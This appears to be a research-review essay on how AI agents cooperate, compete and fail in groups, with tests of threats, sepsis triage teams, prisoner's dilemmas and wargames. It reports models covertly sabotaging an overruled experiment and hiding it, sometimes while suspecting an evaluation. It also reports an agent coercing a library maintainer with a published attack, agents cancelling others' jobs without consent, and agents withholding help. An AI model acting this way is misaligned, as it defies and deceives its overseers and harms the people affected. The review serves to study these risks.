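Newer models have misbehaved in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI lab whose managers had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though they sometimes interfered openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular, so the results are a poor basis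 for ranking models.

There has also been at least one real attempt at coercion. A maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Much less research covers AIs that threaten one another. Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals using threats written in advance. In one, a businessman hints that unless he gets a city contract, he will hire a private investigator to dig up dirt on the mayor. Such tests can show how an AI responds to a threat, but not whether another AI would make that threat, or learn to make a better one after a refusal. Payne's tournament had AIs on both sides, but they were already in a crisis when it began.

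### One agent for everyone, or one each

Rivals can also do badly by failing to coordinate, even when none of them threatens anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings where there was not enough of something for everyone: researchers shared a computing budget, programmers a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients a full clinic calendar, and groups of friends or travellers an order or a booking.

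These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the agents in a team could send each other messages:

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Value of added code, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

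In the fourth setting, one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and this became more common as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a more aggressive agent could sometimes raise the group's total while leaving its neighbours worse off.

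Messaging did not always help the agents. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5 percent of the time with messaging and 81 percent without it, counting only runs that both versions completed. In group orders and bookings, the agent finalising the purchase often had not yet read another agent's request, although the request had nearly always been sent by then.

The best remedy depended on the setting:

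- With the computing budget, adding an agent to lead the team improved results at every team size. A lead with instructions to put the most valuable work first beat the single agent in teams of four and eight, but not in the largest teams.
- In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all knew which code had priority.
- At the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent's 84.3 percent.
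- For group orders and bookings, the researchers reran failed attempts but made each agent read its messages before completing the purchase. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent in a plain rerun.

These results support the view that agreements between rivals matter more than how many rivals there are, since in two of the settings common rules closed the gap without putting anyone in charge. The experiment is much weaker evidence for a singleton, because its single agent was trying to serve everyone. The experiment could therefore show the benefits of central coordination but not the danger of a bad ruler. None of the users wanted to harm the others, and the researchers were there to set the rules. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead may not exist where agents simply run into one another.

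AI agents with incompatible instructions can fight each other as well as fail to coordinate. In an experiment reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others were there. The paper, by Paliskara and colleagues, calls the outcome a "turf war". Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but deliberately gave the copies tasks that could not all succeed. The experiment shows that identical AIs can fight when their owners want different things, but not how often this happens.

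Similar agents can also do worse as a group when they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents had to spread out to complete eight jobs. Groups of OpenAI's Sol model completed 6 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, which gave them a way to choose differently, but only 5.12 when all the agents saw the same number. Gemini also improved with different numbers, but every Haiku agent kept making the same choice.

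### Dangers that nobody on a team takes responsibility for

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of AI agents can overlook dangers that a single agent would catch. Supporters of rival AIs hope for the opposite effect. However, the study looked at teammates with a shared goal, not rivals.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

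The researchers gave this task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The team caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between the team and the single agent, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So testing a single agent gave little idea of how a team of the same model would behave.

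Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Each programmer worked on one part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. When the researchers took these three behaviours into account, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation fit the news task less well.

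Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the system. The lead helped mainly by getting someone to test and fix the system, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of it.

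The study used only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour. The researchers chose tasks where earlier work had already found a gap. A higher safety score is not always better, because software that treated every patient would catch every case at enormous expense. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance between safety and expense.

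This is only limited evidence against relying on rivals as a check, because rival developers have more reason than teammates to look for each other's mistakes. But rivals could also leave a shared danger for someone else to deal with, as the countries that might have stopped Hitler did in the 1930s. The remedy would also be harder for rivals to adopt, because they would be reluctant to give anyone the power to change their systems.

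### Whether more capable models cooperate better

So far, how much an AI model cooperates seems to depend more on who trained it than on how capable it is, so rivalry won't necessarily grow safer as AIs improve. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Anthropic's four leading models cooperated about 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5 and 6.3 percent of the time. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

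Models that cooperated more often did not make smaller demands when bargaining. A developer could therefore make an AI cooperate more often without reducing the risk that its demands clash with another party's.

Stronger reasoning might reduce cooperation in some games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a benchmark in which stronger reasoners were more likely to defect in games played once. Defecting is the standard rational choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so this result is less worrying than it would be if the models also defected when they could build a reputation or sign a binding contract.

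Some capable models have withheld help even when they had nothing to lose by giving it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could share information freely, and there was no market or money. OpenAI's o3 still treated information as something to trade, and wrote that one item would be "a great bargaining chip". GPT-4.1-mini rarely tried to withhold anything but got poor results because it was not competent enough at the task. More capable agents could therefore fail less often through incompetence but withhold help more often.

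High cooperation can also be a weakness, because an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. GPT-5.2 was exploited this way in Payne's open-ended games, where its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 percent of the time when they kept the same partner but only 29 percent when their partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, and changing partners had little effect on them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) similarly found that models cooperated without adjusting to their partners in a game where a group shares a risk.

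More memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the small model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when shown one past round, but only 25 percent of the time when shown 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in both cases. Rivals that deal with each other for years will build up long histories, so a short test may be a poor guide to how they would end up.

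An AI system can decide whether to cooperate with a rival by reading its code, and more capable systems are clearly better at this. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. More recently, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs, and the models included methods for analysing an opponent's code and adapting to it. These methods could help a program exploit its opponent as well as cooperate.

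### How much such tests can show

The models in these experiments have nothing real to lose, which probably makes simulated nuclear war too easy to choose. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A researcher could therefore judge the same model cautious or reckless, depending on how they framed the decision.

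Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. In the fictional lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues note that a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Suspecting a test could make a model look safer than it is in a blackmail test, but more dangerous than it is in a wargame.

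Matlin (2026), in *Position*, raises another problem with open-ended wargames. A language model may both play the leaders and decide the results of their actions, so an escalation could come from the model's rulings as referee instead of the leaders' choices. He thinks such games are useful for exposing failures but are not reliable evidence that an AI is safe to use in a crisis.

The worst outcomes in dispute are also much rarer than anything these tests can measure. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even after 200 clean runs, the rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. In the invented example of a future with one power or several, a difference of two percentage points in the chance of threats being carried out on a mass scale was enough to change which future was better.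 Showing that a rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean runs, and a single pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. The runs would also have to resemble a confrontation between superintelligent rivals, which nobody yet knows how to simulate.
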